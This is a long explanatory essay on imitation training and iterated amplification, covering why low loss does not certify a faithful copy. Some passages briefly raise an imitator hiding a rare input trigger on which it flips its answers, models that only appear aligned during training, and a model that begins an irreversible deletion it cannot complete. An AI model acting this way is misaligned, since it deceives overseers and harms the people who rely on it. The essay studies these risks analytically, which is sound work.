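# Why low imitation loss does not certify a faithful copy of the imitated system

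## Imitation training and what its loss measures

Imitation training is a machine-learning method in which developers train a model, the imitator, to reproduce the answers of another system. The imitated system can be a person, another model, or a person who works with the help of models. Developers collect queries, record how the imitated system answers them, and adjust the imitator until it gives high probability to those answers. They usually do this because the imitated system gives good answers slowly, and the imitator can give nearly the same answers fast.

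Developers track imitation training with the imitation loss, which is the average penalty the imitator incurs for giving low probability to the imitated system's answers. A low loss shows that the two systems agree, on average, on queries like those in the sample. Anyone who wants to use the imitator in place of the original usually needs more, such as agreement on queries nobody has tried, a similar way of arriving at answers, or the same motivations behind them. A low loss does not certify any of these. To certify a claim is to establish it with a stated bound on the chance of error that holds whatever the truth turns out to be.

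### Amplification, distillation and HCH

The difference matters most where a safety argument depends on the copy being a good one, as in iterated amplification. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed this method for tasks such as designing a transit system, where a person can neither demonstrate the right answer nor reliably judge one. A human who cannot answer a hard question alone breaks it into subquestions, passes these to copies of the current model, and combines the subanswers. The human and the copies together form the amplified overseer, which is better than the model alone but slow, because each answer takes several calls to the model and some of the human's time. In the distillation step, the model therefore learns to predict the overseer's answers directly. The improved model then assists the human in the next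 round, which makes the overseer stronger, and the cycle repeats.

At first the model answers at random, which gives the human no useful help, so the model can learn only the simple answers that the human gives unaided. Once the model has learned those, the human can use them as parts of slightly harder answers, which the model then learns too.

Christiano and his co-authors tried the scheme on five algorithmic puzzles, with a hand-written program in the human's role. In one puzzle, the model receives a rule σ that sends each of up to 64 items to another item, and it must find where item x ends up after k applications of the rule. For k = 13, the overseer asks where x lands after six applications, asks where that item lands after six more, and looks up the last step itself. To call the program less often, they trained a second model to imitate its choice of subquestions and its final answers.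 The main model then learned to imitate an overseer that used this second model in place of the program. Learning the puzzles from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. The amplification runs called the program between 6,000 and 24,000 times, depending on the puzzle, and learned almost as quickly. On the permutation puzzle, the model's accuracy stayed below the overseer's throughout training, as one would expect when the overseer it imitates keeps changing.

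These results show that the loop can run stably without an outside measure of correctness. They are not evidence about copying people, since no person took part.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) defines imitative amplification, the version of the scheme that relies on imitation alone, as repeatedly training a model M to imitate Amp(M), the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to M. If this process converged, M would give the same answers as a human who can consult M. This fixed point is called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano's *Humans consulting HCH* illustrates it with a man named Hugh, who has a machine that answers every question exactly as he would if he could consult the machine. Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on down an endless tree.

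The safety case depends heavily on HCH, the limit of imitative amplification. Hubinger hopes that imitative amplification aims at something safe because this limit consists entirely of humans, whom one can choose and instruct. But he says that reaching it requires M to become a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, which takes unlimited training data, an unlimited model and unlimited training time. A reader's comment on Christiano's post raises a similar obstacle. With a real prediction algorithm, the bottom level is a learned prediction of what the human would output, and each higher level is a learned prediction of the level before it. Every level needs its own training process, so the full structure would need infinitely many of them.

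No developer meets these conditions. A developer has only a finite model, a finite sample of the overseer's answers, and a loss. A developer who argues that the trained model is safe because HCH is safe must also argue that the model resembles HCH, and the loss is the first evidence anyone would offer for that resemblance.

### What the number contains

Suppose that on some query x the imitated system gives answer a with probability p(a), and the imitator gives it with probability q(a). The standard penalty when the imitated system in fact answers a is −ln q(a). This is zero if the imitator was certain of that answer and grows without limit as q(a) approaches zero. For a model that writes its answer one symbol at a time, q(a) is the product of the probabilities of the successive symbols, so the penalty is a sum over symbols. The average penalty on the query, weighted by how often each answer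 comes up, is the cross-entropy, and it splits into two parts:

cross-entropy = −Σ p(a) ln q(a) = [−Σ p(a) ln p(a)] + [Σ p(a) ln (p(a)/q(a))]

The left bracket is the entropy of the imitated system, which measures how variable its answers are. No imitator can reduce it, so training can shrink only the right bracket. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only where p and q are the same. The imitation loss is the cross-entropy averaged over the query distribution, which supplies both the training and the test queries.

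Suppose the overseer answers yes to a yes/no query with probability 0.90, and the model gives yes a probability of 0.88. The loss is −ln 0.88, about 0.128 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), when the overseer says yes, and −ln 0.12, about 2.120 nats, when the overseer says no. Weighted by 0.90 and 0.10, these average 0.327 nats. The entropy of the overseer's own answers accounts for 0.325 of this and the model's divergence from the overseer for only about 0.002, so the imitation on this query is very good.

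A loss value is therefore hard to interpret by itself. Suppose a more consistent overseer says yes with probability 0.98, and a poor imitator gives yes a probability of about 0.736. The cross-entropy is again 0.327, but the entropy is now 0.098 and the divergence is 0.229, more than a hundred times the divergence in the first case. To tell the two cases apart, a developer has to find out how variable the overseer's answers are, for instance by asking it the same query many times. Training data with one recorded answer per query do not show this directly.

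Averaging over queries can also hide severe failures of imitation on rare queries. Suppose the overseer always says yes to a certain kind of query, the model gives yes a probability of 0.001 there, and such queries make up one in 100,000 of the distribution. The penalty on each of them is 6.9 nats, but together they add only about 0.00007 nats to the average, a small fraction of the harmless divergence in the 0.90 and 0.88 example. Queries that never occur in the distribution add nothing, so even a divergence of exactly zero would not determine how the model answers them.

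### What a held-out test establishes

A low loss on the training queries could in principle come from memorization. To check for this, developers usually compare the two systems on held-out queries, which were not used in training. This test is very useful, and its value can be stated exactly.

The relevant result is old and simple. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, states it for a classifier and its errors, and it carries over directly if an "error" is a query on which the imitator and the imitated system disagree. Suppose the true rate of disagreement is ε. The chance of seeing no disagreement on m independent queries is then (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If that chance is below 5 percent, a clean result would have been a surprise, so one can set e^(−εm) equal to 0.05 and solve:

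ε ≤ ln(1/0.05) / m ≈ 3/m

With m = 10,000 and no disagreements, the disagreement rate is at most about 3 in 10,000, with 95 percent confidence. This means that, whatever the true rate is, a developer who applies this rule will state too low a bound at most one time in twenty. Doctors know the formula as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications, to remind them that zero complications in n patients is compatible with a risk of up to 3/n.

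The method still works when there are a few disagreements. For that case, Langford gives a version that uses the same KL divergence as above, but between the observed disagreement rate and the possible true rate. Five disagreements in 10,000 queries give an upper bound of about 13 in 10,000 on the true rate.

This is a certificate in the full sense, and it requires only that the test queries be independent draws from one distribution and that the model be final before anyone looks at the test. Langford calls independence the only unverifiable assumption in the framework. For imitation, the imitated system must in practice also have settled answers. An overseer who says yes nine times in ten will disagree with a perfect copy of itself 18 percent of the time if both answer at random from the same probabilities. For such an overseer one would want to bound the divergence, which is harder because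 the penalty has no upper limit. An answer to which the model gives a probability of one in a billion incurs a penalty of almost 21 nats, and a sample that happens to miss that answer won't reveal the penalty. Developers would have to cap the penalty first, for example by not letting any probability fall below a fixed floor.

Developers can also break the conditions without noticing. If they keep checking the bound and stop testing once it looks good enough, they are no longer running the test that the formula describes. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for a related quantity, the chance that the next output contains a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. Its upper bound on that chance stays valid however often the tester inspects it and whenever the tester stops. In its basic form,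 the bound still assumes independent draws from the deployment distribution. The paper extends it to tests on a different distribution, but only for known shifts, so it doesn't help a developer who cannot say how future queries will differ from the test queries.

In iterated amplification, the model answers both the questions people care about and the subquestions the human asks along the way, which can look quite different. Christiano and colleagues point out that the training distribution must be broad enough to cover both, and they chose the distributions in their puzzles to ensure this. Passing a test on top-level questions alone would not bound the model's error rate on subquestions. Even with full coverage, small error rates add up. In the puzzle experiments, one run of the overseer called the model between 3 and 10 times, so a disagreement rate of 3 in 10,000 per call allows at least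 one bad subanswer in up to 3 runs per 1,000.

The rarer a failure is, the larger the test needed to bound its rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. The same mathematics applies if one counts disagreements instead of harmful outputs. Kaur asks how much a clean result should shift the odds between a given failure rate and half that rate. For a rate of one in a hundred, 138 clean prompts are enough to shift the odds by a factor of two. For rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts are not enough. Kaur thinks a test must meet two requirements besides sample size. Its inputs must represent the inputs in deployment, and passing must reflect some general property of the model, beyond its having learned to pass. The figure of 3 in 10,000 addresses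 only sample size, so the other two requirements must be argued separately.

### From sample to function, and from function to computation

A low loss does not establish that a copy is faithful, for two separate reasons. The loss is measured on a sample of queries, so the copy may still differ from the imitated system in its function, which is the mapping from every possible query to an answer or to a distribution over answers. Even if the functions match, the copy may differ in its computation, the internal steps by which a system produces its answers.

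A small example shows how many functions can fit the same sample. Let each query be a string of 20 bits and each answer a yes or no, so that there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible queries. Suppose the imitator has seen the overseer's answers to 10,000 different queries and reproduces them all. It could answer either way on each of the remaining 1,038,576 queries, so 2^1,038,576 different functions fit the data perfectly and have the same training loss.

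Most of those functions give effectively random answers outside the sample, and a held-out test would expose them within a few dozen queries. The test removes nearly all of the candidates, but a huge number remain. If every query is equally likely, a disagreement rate of 3 in 10,000 corresponds to 314 of the roughly one million queries, and about 2 to the power 4,123 functions differ from the overseer's on no more than 314 queries.

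The differences can also be systematic. An imitator could copy the overseer on every query except those whose first 16 bits match a particular pattern, and give the opposite answer on those. Only 16 queries have the pattern. A test of 10,000 independent queries misses all of them about 86 percent of the time, and the bound it then gives is correct, because the overall disagreement rate is tiny. But someone who knows the pattern can make the imitator disagree with the overseer on every query they send.

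A developer could close this gap for 20-bit queries by trying every one, since there are only about a million. This is not feasible for ordinary language, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 strings of 20 words. Most of these are nonsense, but the sensible ones are still far too many to try.

Even if someone checked all 1,048,576 queries and found no disagreement, that would settle which function is computed but not how. In the permutation puzzle, the overseer finds the result of 13 applications by going six steps, six more, and then one. A different procedure starts at x and applies the rule until it returns to x, counts the length of that cycle, divides 13 by the length, and steps forward from x by the remainder. The two procedures share no intermediate questions except lookups of single steps, but they give the same answer for every rule, every x and every k, so no record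 of answers, however long, could distinguish them.

Christiano and colleagues write that the procedure learned through amplification will generally not mirror the decomposition used in training, and that the model may come to solve a problem as a whole where the overseer broke it into parts. They consider this an advantage, because solving the parts independently can be very inefficient. Hubinger adds that the model has to compress what its targets do if amplification is to compete with other training methods. A distilled model that repeated every step of the slow overseer would be just as slow. Developers who distill therefore intend the model to compute differently from the overseer, so anyone who calls the result faithful has to specify in which of several senses.

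How an imitator computes its answers matters because nobody has checked that they match the original's on every query. If they were sure to match, there would be a strong case for ignoring the computation. Training adjusts a network's weights until the network carries out some computation that fits the sample, rather than picking a function from a list of 2 to the power 1,038,576 entries. That computation then determines the answers to all the other queries. For the permutation puzzle, both procedures are correct, so the choice between them is harmless. When two computations agree on the sample but differ elsewhere, the choice determines how the imitator behaves in every situation that nobody tested.

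By assumption, all the candidates fit the data equally well, so the choice among them depends on inductive bias. This is everything apart from the data that leads training to one fitting solution rather than another: the network's architecture, its starting weights, the optimizer that adjusts them, and any regularization, meaning extra penalties or limits that discourage some solutions. Inductive bias fills both gaps at once, because selecting a computation also fixes the function. It may well fill them the way developers would like, and the success of ordinary machine learning on fresh test data suggests that it often does for familiar kinds of queries. But that is a claim about the training process, and a low loss is not evidence for it beyond the queries tested. Hubinger wrote in 2020 that "we don't understand our models' inductive biases very well", though he thought it entirely possible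 that they would turn out to work against models that only appear aligned during training. The versions of imitative amplification covered in his overview do not rely on this; they add checks in which the overseer looks for deceptive or catastrophic behavior in the model.

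## Four meanings of a faithful copy

A developer who calls an imitator faithful could be making any of four claims about it and the imitated system:

- They agree on the sample. They give the same answers, or nearly the same distribution of answers, to queries drawn from the query distribution.
- They have the same function. They would give the same answer to every possible query, including the ones nobody will ever ask.
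- They carry out the same computation. They reach their answers through the same internal steps.
- They have the same motivations. Their choices serve the same ends.

A claim about computation must specify a level of description. A phone and a mainframe that run the same sorting program make the same comparisons in the same order, although their circuits have little in common. For an overseer who breaks questions into parts, the natural level is the series of subquestions and subanswers.

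### Which claims follow from which

If two systems carry out the same computation on every query, they have the same function, because the same steps from the same input give the same answer. If they have the same function, they agree on every sample. But comparing internal steps only on sampled queries could miss an imitator that uses different steps on other queries, so looking inside a model does not by itself show that it matches the original beyond the sample.

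Two examples from the previous section show that the reverse implications fail. An imitator that flips the overseer's answer whenever a query starts with a rare 16-bit pattern will pass most tests on samples, but its function differs from the overseer's. The two procedures for the permutation puzzle have the same function but different computations.

Motivations fit less neatly into this order. A beginner and a master may both want only to win at chess, yet they choose different moves by different reasoning, so shared motivations guarantee none of the other three claims. Shared answers don't guarantee shared motivations either. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) adapts Hilary Putnam's example of perfect actors, who feel no pain but want so strongly to appear in pain that they are disposed to behave exactly like people who feel it. The actors behave this way to be convincing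 rather than to get relief.

Running the same computation as the original comes closest to guaranteeing that a copy has the same motivations, at least if motivations depend only on what happens inside a system. Even then, the motivations can differ, because some wishes refer to whoever has them. Two exact duplicates of a person who wants to be rich reason identically, but each wants the money for himself.

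### Block's lookup machine

Block imagined a machine to defend what he calls psychologism, the view that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. Suppose a team of programmers lists every conversation that fits into an hour of typing and has one party whose replies all make sense. The list is finite because only so many strings can be typed in an hour. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the second sentence. After each further response from the interrogator, the machine keeps only the conversations that match everything typed so far and picks its next reply in the same way. It always has a sensible reply, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

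To make the replies convincing, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would answer. Block admits he has not quite shown that the machine could duplicate a real person, but suggests the programmers could work out her exact answers from a psychological theory of her. The machine and Bertha would then have the same function for conversations of up to an hour. They would not share a computation or motivations, since the machine only matches strings and Bertha may be humoring her nephew.

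One objection is that nobody could build this machine. If 10^15 sentences of 20 words make sense, and a conversation contains 100 of them, the list has 10^1500 entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is refuting a claim about the concept of intelligence.

Block's machine, which looks up its answers in a stored list, proves that a system's answers do not determine how it computes them. That logical possibility is not enough to support a worry about trained models, because it gives no reason to expect that training will produce an unfaithful computation. No network has room for such a list, so an imitator that does well on fresh queries must be working out its answers somehow.

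Block also warns against requiring too much similarity. He imagines Martians who behave just as we do but whose minds work differently. One species might reason directly with English sentences, while the other first translates them into a logical notation. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call the Martians unintelligent for this reason. His view rules out certain ways of producing an answer without prescribing any particular one. This seems to me the more useful standard for imitators too, because a developer wants to exclude the computations that would go wrong on untested queries, and many others may be acceptable.

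### Chess without search

In one chess experiment, the copy could not repeat the original's computation. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, evaluates a move by searching through possible continuations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to train a network to reproduce the results of this search without searching. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position for a twentieth of a second. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning and took about 8,864 days of computing time.

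The largest network, a transformer with 270 million weights, receives a position and a move and predicts which of 128 equal bands Stockfish's estimate falls into. To play, a program queries the network about each legal move and picks the one with the highest expected value, without exploring the opponent's replies. A decision takes about 57 milliseconds on average, compared with 1.5 seconds for Stockfish at the setting that produced the labels.

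The network had not simply memorized Stockfish's answers. Only 14.7 percent of the positions in the ordinary test set, mostly openings, had appeared in training, as had 1.33 percent of the starting positions in a set of 10,000 puzzles. The network solved 95.4 percent of the puzzles and Stockfish solved 99.8 percent, which means the network failed about 460 and Stockfish about 20. In a tournament among programs, the network reached an Elo rating of 2299 and Stockfish 2711. A player that far behind can expect roughly 9 points from 100 games.

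The network reached a rating of 2895 in blitz games against humans on Lichess. Ruoss and his co-authors call this grandmaster level. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) think the evidence doesn't justify that label, because online blitz ratings are well above over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls.

The known failures come from several different sources:

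- The network receives the current position without the history of the game, so it cannot tell when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. Stockfish receives the moves as well. No amount of training could give the two the same function, since situations that differ for Stockfish are identical for the network.
- Ruoss and his co-authors recorded every forced mate as a 100 percent chance of winning, whether it took three moves or five. In a won position the program may therefore start one winning line, drift into another, and eventually draw or even lose.
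- The network makes occasional tactical blunders. Chess masters who reviewed its games found that a single blunder explained most of its losses to other programs.

The researchers patched the first two problems by hand. They assigned a value of 50 percent to any move that would cause a threefold repetition. When the network rated its five best moves above 99 percent and Stockfish confirmed this, they let Stockfish choose among them. Stockfish, the imitated system, therefore chose some of the moves in won positions.

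They also tried a smaller network, with 9 million weights, on Fischer random chess, which starts with the back-row pieces shuffled. Its rating against other programs fell from 2054 to 1539. The rules for moving the pieces hardly change, so much of what the network had learned evidently depended on familiar openings and the positions that follow from them. But without a rating for Stockfish in the same variant, we can't tell how much of the drop reflects worse imitation.

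By the standards above, the chess network agrees with Stockfish fairly well on the sample, but it has a different function and carries out a different computation. The two share a motivation in a limited sense, since both choose the move with the highest estimated chance of winning, but their estimates can favor different moves. The chess masters found that the network had an aggressive style of its own, with sacrifices that Stockfish sometimes rated as unsound. Its training targets were Stockfish's estimates, so the style probably comes from errors in predicting them.

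Later networks are stronger but have not closed the gap. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a 191-million-weight network on games another network had played using search. It reached a rating of 2374 when it chose a move in a single evaluation, and 2466 when it evaluated the position after each legal move. *Chessformer* sets the 2024 network at 2299 on its rating scale, so both figures appear to be well below the 2711 of the Stockfish setting, although ratings from separate tournaments are only roughly comparable. The paper's first experiments also suggested that the strength of the searching teacher mattered far more than the kind of network inside it. Games from convolutional networks and from transformers produced students of virtually identical strength.

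### When the imitator cannot match the original

These networks are useful because they skip the search, just as a distilled model is useful because it skips the overseer's steps. In iterated amplification, the amount of computation would grow exponentially if the model copied every step. If an overseer calls the model five times per question, and each call repeats all the work of the previous round's overseer, then after ten rounds one answer takes 5^10, or almost ten million, calls at the bottom level. Since developers cannot aim to reproduce the same computation through distillation, they have to decide which differences between the copy and the original matter.

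The imitation loss is a poor basis for this decision. Christiano's *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital from his AI control blog, considers a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Its great attraction is that it would never do anything the user wouldn't do, but this holds only if it can match the user. Christiano expects that most realistic systems won't be able to do so exactly in any rich domain.

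His example is a robot that learns to stack blocks from a human. The human succeeds 95 percent of the time, in about three seconds, and the pile collapses the other 5 percent. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can make the pile collapse just as the human does. By many natural measures of closeness, the robot imitates the human best by failing every time.

The loss is lower if the robot lets the pile collapse than if it stacks slowly. Suppose the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of a fast stack whatever it does. The human's fast stacks then add 0.95 × 13.8, or about 13.1 nats, to the loss in every case. If the robot almost always stacks slowly and lets the pile collapse only one time in a million, the human's collapses add another 0.05 × 13.8, or about 0.7 nats. If the robot almost always lets the pile collapse, they add almost nothing. Slow stacking does not reduce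 the loss because the human never does it, even though everyone wants the robot to stack slowly.

A developer could fix this case by recording only whether the blocks end up stacked, but the loss would then reflect the developer's decision that speed doesn't matter. Christiano doubts that there is an easy and principled fix for the general problem.

Long plans raise a similar difficulty. Suppose an overseer repairs a database by deleting the damaged tables and then rebuilding them with a method the model cannot learn. The loss is a sum over steps, and the term for the first step depends only on the probability the model gives to deletion. The model reduces this term by deleting as often as the overseer does. Its inability to rebuild the tables raises only the later terms. The model with the lowest loss may therefore start a repair that it cannot finish. A model that declined the job would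 do less harm but have a higher loss, because the overseer in the training data does not decline. This could become more common in iterated amplification if each round strengthens the overseer while the model stays the same size.

As a fallback, Christiano would let the system maximize either the quality of the outcome or a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behavior. Miłosz and his co-authors tried a version of this in chess. They argue that search results are only a noisy guide to the best move for a player who won't be searching, and that such a player also reaches different positions from one who does. They therefore trained the network from *Chessformer* further through self-play, with rewards based on winning.

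Their preferred method gained at most about 17 Elo points, with a margin of error of 8, and they warn that picking the best of many configurations probably inflates this figure. In this domain, imitating a stronger player seems to have lost little playing strength that 2,000 steps of further training could recover. The training objective can matter much more. A version they trained only on puzzles solved 96.8 percent of them, up from 93.9, but its rating fell by 258 points and it lost 730 of 1,000 games against the network it started from.

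### Does the computation matter if the function is the same?

A natural response is that how a copy works doesn't matter if it gives the right answers everywhere. Block quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who thought we could credit a robot with knowing a language as rightly as we credit a human speaker, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different. Block reads Dummett as saying that internal processing matters only insofar as it affects actual and potential behavior.

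For a model with fixed weights, I think a copy that computes the same function is faithful as far as behavior goes. If a query includes everything the model receives, such as the whole conversation so far, then two models with the same function will give the same help and do the same harm in every situation. A hidden motive that would never change any answer can do no damage through the answers. The models might differ in speed or running costs, but people who worry about faithfulness are not usually worried about those.

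Two models that compute the same function can differ after the same further training, because training acts on their weights. This matters because developers usually train a model further, and in iterated amplification they do so in every round. Suppose the only queries are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and two models both answer each query with the number itself. One model stores a single weight, w = 1, and multiplies the query by it. The other stores three separate answers. A developer then decides that the answer to 1 should be 2, and trains both models on that one example until they fit it. The multiplying model now has w = 2 and answers 2, 4 and 6, while the storing model answers 2, 2 and 3, so they disagree on two of the three queries.

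Block's machine is an extreme case of the storing model. Its programmers would have to revise the list periodically to keep it up to date with the news, whereas Aunt Bertha could read a newspaper.

The chess experiments provide weaker evidence for the same point. Miłosz and his co-authors found that their training taught the network to solve puzzles on which it had originally ranked the winning move second or third, but none on which it had given the solution a probability below about 0.05. Two networks that choose the same moves could therefore respond very differently to the same training. But those probabilities are also outputs, so networks that differ in them compute different functions if the whole distribution over moves counts as the output. The example with three queries doesn't have this problem, because its two models give identical answers in full.

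Later modification causes the same problem without any training. For example, a user can give Stockfish more time to search. Even if a network agreed in every position with Stockfish at a twentieth of a second per move, the two could disagree once the user increased that time, because the network has no search to extend.

Block considers a similar objection. A critic points out that people could converse forever if one ignores boredom, death and limits on memory, while Block's machine would run out of strings. Block concedes this but adds that the critic can describe this ability only by referring to mental mechanisms and what they would do with unlimited memory, which is what a behaviorist wanted to avoid. Predicting what a modified model will do also requires knowing about its mechanisms, because its behavior before the change is not enough.

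Compression can also make two models that compute the same function behave differently. Developers often store weights with fewer digits to reduce the computing resources a model needs. Suppose one model computes its answer as 1 times the query, and another computes it as (2000.4 − 1999.4) times the query. If a developer rounds every weight to three significant digits, the first calculation is unchanged, but the second becomes (2000 − 2000) times the query, which is always zero. This example proves only that such a failure is possible, and trained networks may well tolerate rounding much better. But a test of the original model does not certify the compressed one, so the developer has to repeat the test after compression.

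## Different computations behind the same outputs

Block's lookup machine and the model that stores three separate answers are hypothetical, so they don't show whether training ever produces different computations with the same answers. Researchers have studied this question by proving results about simplified networks and by examining the internal computations of small trained networks.

A comparison of networks has to ignore differences that don't matter. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, which each add up their weighted inputs and pass on a number. The order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so swapping two of them along with their connections doesn't change the network's output. For a layer with 1,024 neurons, the number of equivalent orderings has 2,640 digits. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) list several other changes of this kind in *Not all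 solutions are created equal*. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling such a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output, and neither does adding a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero.

Two networks with different weights may therefore perform the same computation, differing only in the order and scale of their units. To find out whether they compute differently, researchers usually compare their representations (the numbers that a layer produces for each input) with a similarity measure that ignores reordering and rescaling.

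### What identical outputs guarantee

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study how far a model's outputs determine its representations. They consider models that assign probabilities to answers in the following way, where the sum runs over all possible answers y′:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

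Here f(x), the embedding, is a list of M numbers that the last layer produces for the query x. Every possible answer y has its own list of M numbers, the unembedding g(y). The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to give the answer a score, or logit. The softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities. GPT-2 and similar language models work this way when they predict the next piece of text, and so do many image classifiers.

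Suppose two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every query and every answer. An earlier theorem, on which Nielsen and her co-authors build, shows that their embeddings must then match up to a change of coordinates. The proof is short. Pick one answer y₀ as a reference. The first model's probabilities satisfy

ln [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

and the second model's satisfy the same equation with its own f′ and g′. The left sides are equal, so the right sides must be too. Writing this down for M different answers gives M linear equations for the M numbers in f(x). If the M difference vectors g(y) − g(y₀) point in independent directions, the equations have exactly one solution, which has the form f(x) = A f′(x). The matrix A depends only on the unembeddings, so it is the same for every query.

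The independent directions are part of what the paper calls the diversity condition, which requires the embeddings and the unembeddings to each span all M dimensions. This is possible only if there are more possible answers than dimensions. Language models easily meet this requirement. GPT-2, for example, chooses among about 50,000 pieces of text, and its embeddings have roughly a thousand dimensions.

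A linear map like A is a mild difference between embeddings. If a weighted sum of the first model's embedding reveals whether a sentence is true, a weighted sum of the second model's embedding reveals it too. So for models of this form, identical outputs guarantee quite a lot about the last layer.

### Why a small divergence guarantees much less

No trained imitator reproduces the probabilities exactly, and the guarantee no longer holds when they are slightly off. Nielsen and her co-authors prove that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence even when no linear map brings their embeddings close together.

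For example, suppose two models classify pictures into four classes, using two-dimensional embeddings. The first model's unembeddings all have length ρ, with cat pointing north, dog east, ship south and truck west. Each picture's embedding has length 1 and points in the same direction as the unembedding of the correct answer. The second model is the same, except that dog and ship have swapped directions, both in the unembeddings and in the embeddings of their pictures.

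In the first model, the embeddings of cats and ships are exact opposites, and any linear map would keep them opposite. In the second model they are at right angles, so no linear map turns the first model's embeddings into the second's.

The probabilities can nevertheless be almost identical. Shown a cat, both models give "cat" a score of ρ and "truck" a score of 0. The first gives "dog" 0 and "ship" −ρ, and the second does the reverse. With ρ = 3, both models give "cat" a probability of 0.907, and the KL divergence is 0.129 nats. With ρ = 12, both give it 0.99999, and the divergence is 0.00007. Raising ρ does not change the embeddings. At ρ = 12, the models' probabilities for "dog" still differ by a factor of e^12, or about 160,000. But the KL divergence weights that difference by the first model's probability for "dog", which is about six in a million.

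The general construction likewise permutes the unembeddings, keeps each embedding at the same angle to the unembedding of its own answer, and lengthens the unembeddings. In a simulation, Nielsen and her co-authors increased the length from 3 to 18, and the divergence fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map relates the two sets of embeddings perfectly, never rose above 0.001. So on data with one correct answer per query, two models can both have a loss arbitrarily close to zero and still have unrelated embeddings. An overseer with one settled answer to each query would produce such data.

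Ordinary training can produce a similar result. The same researchers trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, again with two-dimensional embeddings. Trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one run, and between automobiles and horses in another. The test losses were nearly equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem, since the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1 nats, far too large for a good imitation. Fitting ten classes into two dimensions also leaves more room for arbitrary arrangements than a real model would have. The experiment shows that equally good classifiers can organize their classes differently, but not that a close copy can differ from its original in this way.

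### Distances that do constrain the last layer

The theorem does not rule out a better measure of agreement, and the 2025 paper supplies one. This measure compares the two models' log-probabilities without weighting them by how likely the answers are. For each answer, it scales the log-probabilities by how much they vary across queries, then measures how much the gap between the models varies. The distance is essentially the largest of these variations, with a matching term for queries, so disagreement about a very unlikely answer counts in full.

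If this distance is at most ε, the embeddings differ by at most 2Mε, on a scale where 0 is a match and 1 is no relation. The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0005 for a thousand. The two CIFAR-10 models were about 1.55 apart, which is above both thresholds.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, replace this measure with a simpler one, the average squared difference between the two models' logits. They also ask when a small KL divergence would make this distance small. If both models give every answer at least some probability τ, then

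(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (ln τ)² / τ) × KL divergence

With 50,000 possible answers, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.002 nats, which looked excellent for the yes/no overseer, would then guarantee only that the squared logit distance is at most about 47,000. The paper shows that no bound can have a better dependence on τ, apart from the logarithms.

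This has a practical consequence for distillation. The researchers trained a teacher on synthetic pictures of birds from 33 classes, each with an annotated attribute such as the color of the crest. A linear classifier could read the attribute from the teacher's embedding 92 percent of the time. Students trained to match the teacher's class probabilities by minimizing KL divergence classified 93 percent of the birds correctly, compared with the teacher's 91 percent. But a linear classifier could recover the attribute from their embeddings only 6 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for guessing. When students were instead trained to minimize differences between logits, the classifier could recover the attribute 75 percent of the time.

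The students trained on logits also ended up with a smaller KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimize that divergence. Some of the information may therefore have been lost because optimization was less successful, rather than because of the choice of measure. The researchers haven't yet repeated the experiment with language models.

Developers could avoid part of the problem by training on logits when the teacher is a model they can inspect. In iterated amplification they usually can't, because a human who combines subanswers and writes a reply produces no logits. Even asking the person the same question thousands of times would not reveal the relative probabilities of answers they would almost never give.

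### Clock and Pizza

All these results concern the last layer. The theorem does not constrain the network that computes f, so two models could compute identical embeddings by different steps. To compare whole algorithms, researchers need a task small enough to trace from input to output.

Modular addition, in which sums wrap around at some number p as they do on a clock face, has become the standard choice. With p = 12, 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition with p = 59, which gives 3,481 possible input pairs. They concluded that the networks learn at least two algorithms, which they call Clock and Pizza.

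Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers evenly around a circle. With p = 12 and angles measured from 0, 10 is at 300 degrees, or (0.5, −0.866), and 3 is at 90 degrees, or (0, 1). The correct answer, 1, is at 30 degrees.

The Clock algorithm adds the angles, using the identities for the cosine and sine of a sum:

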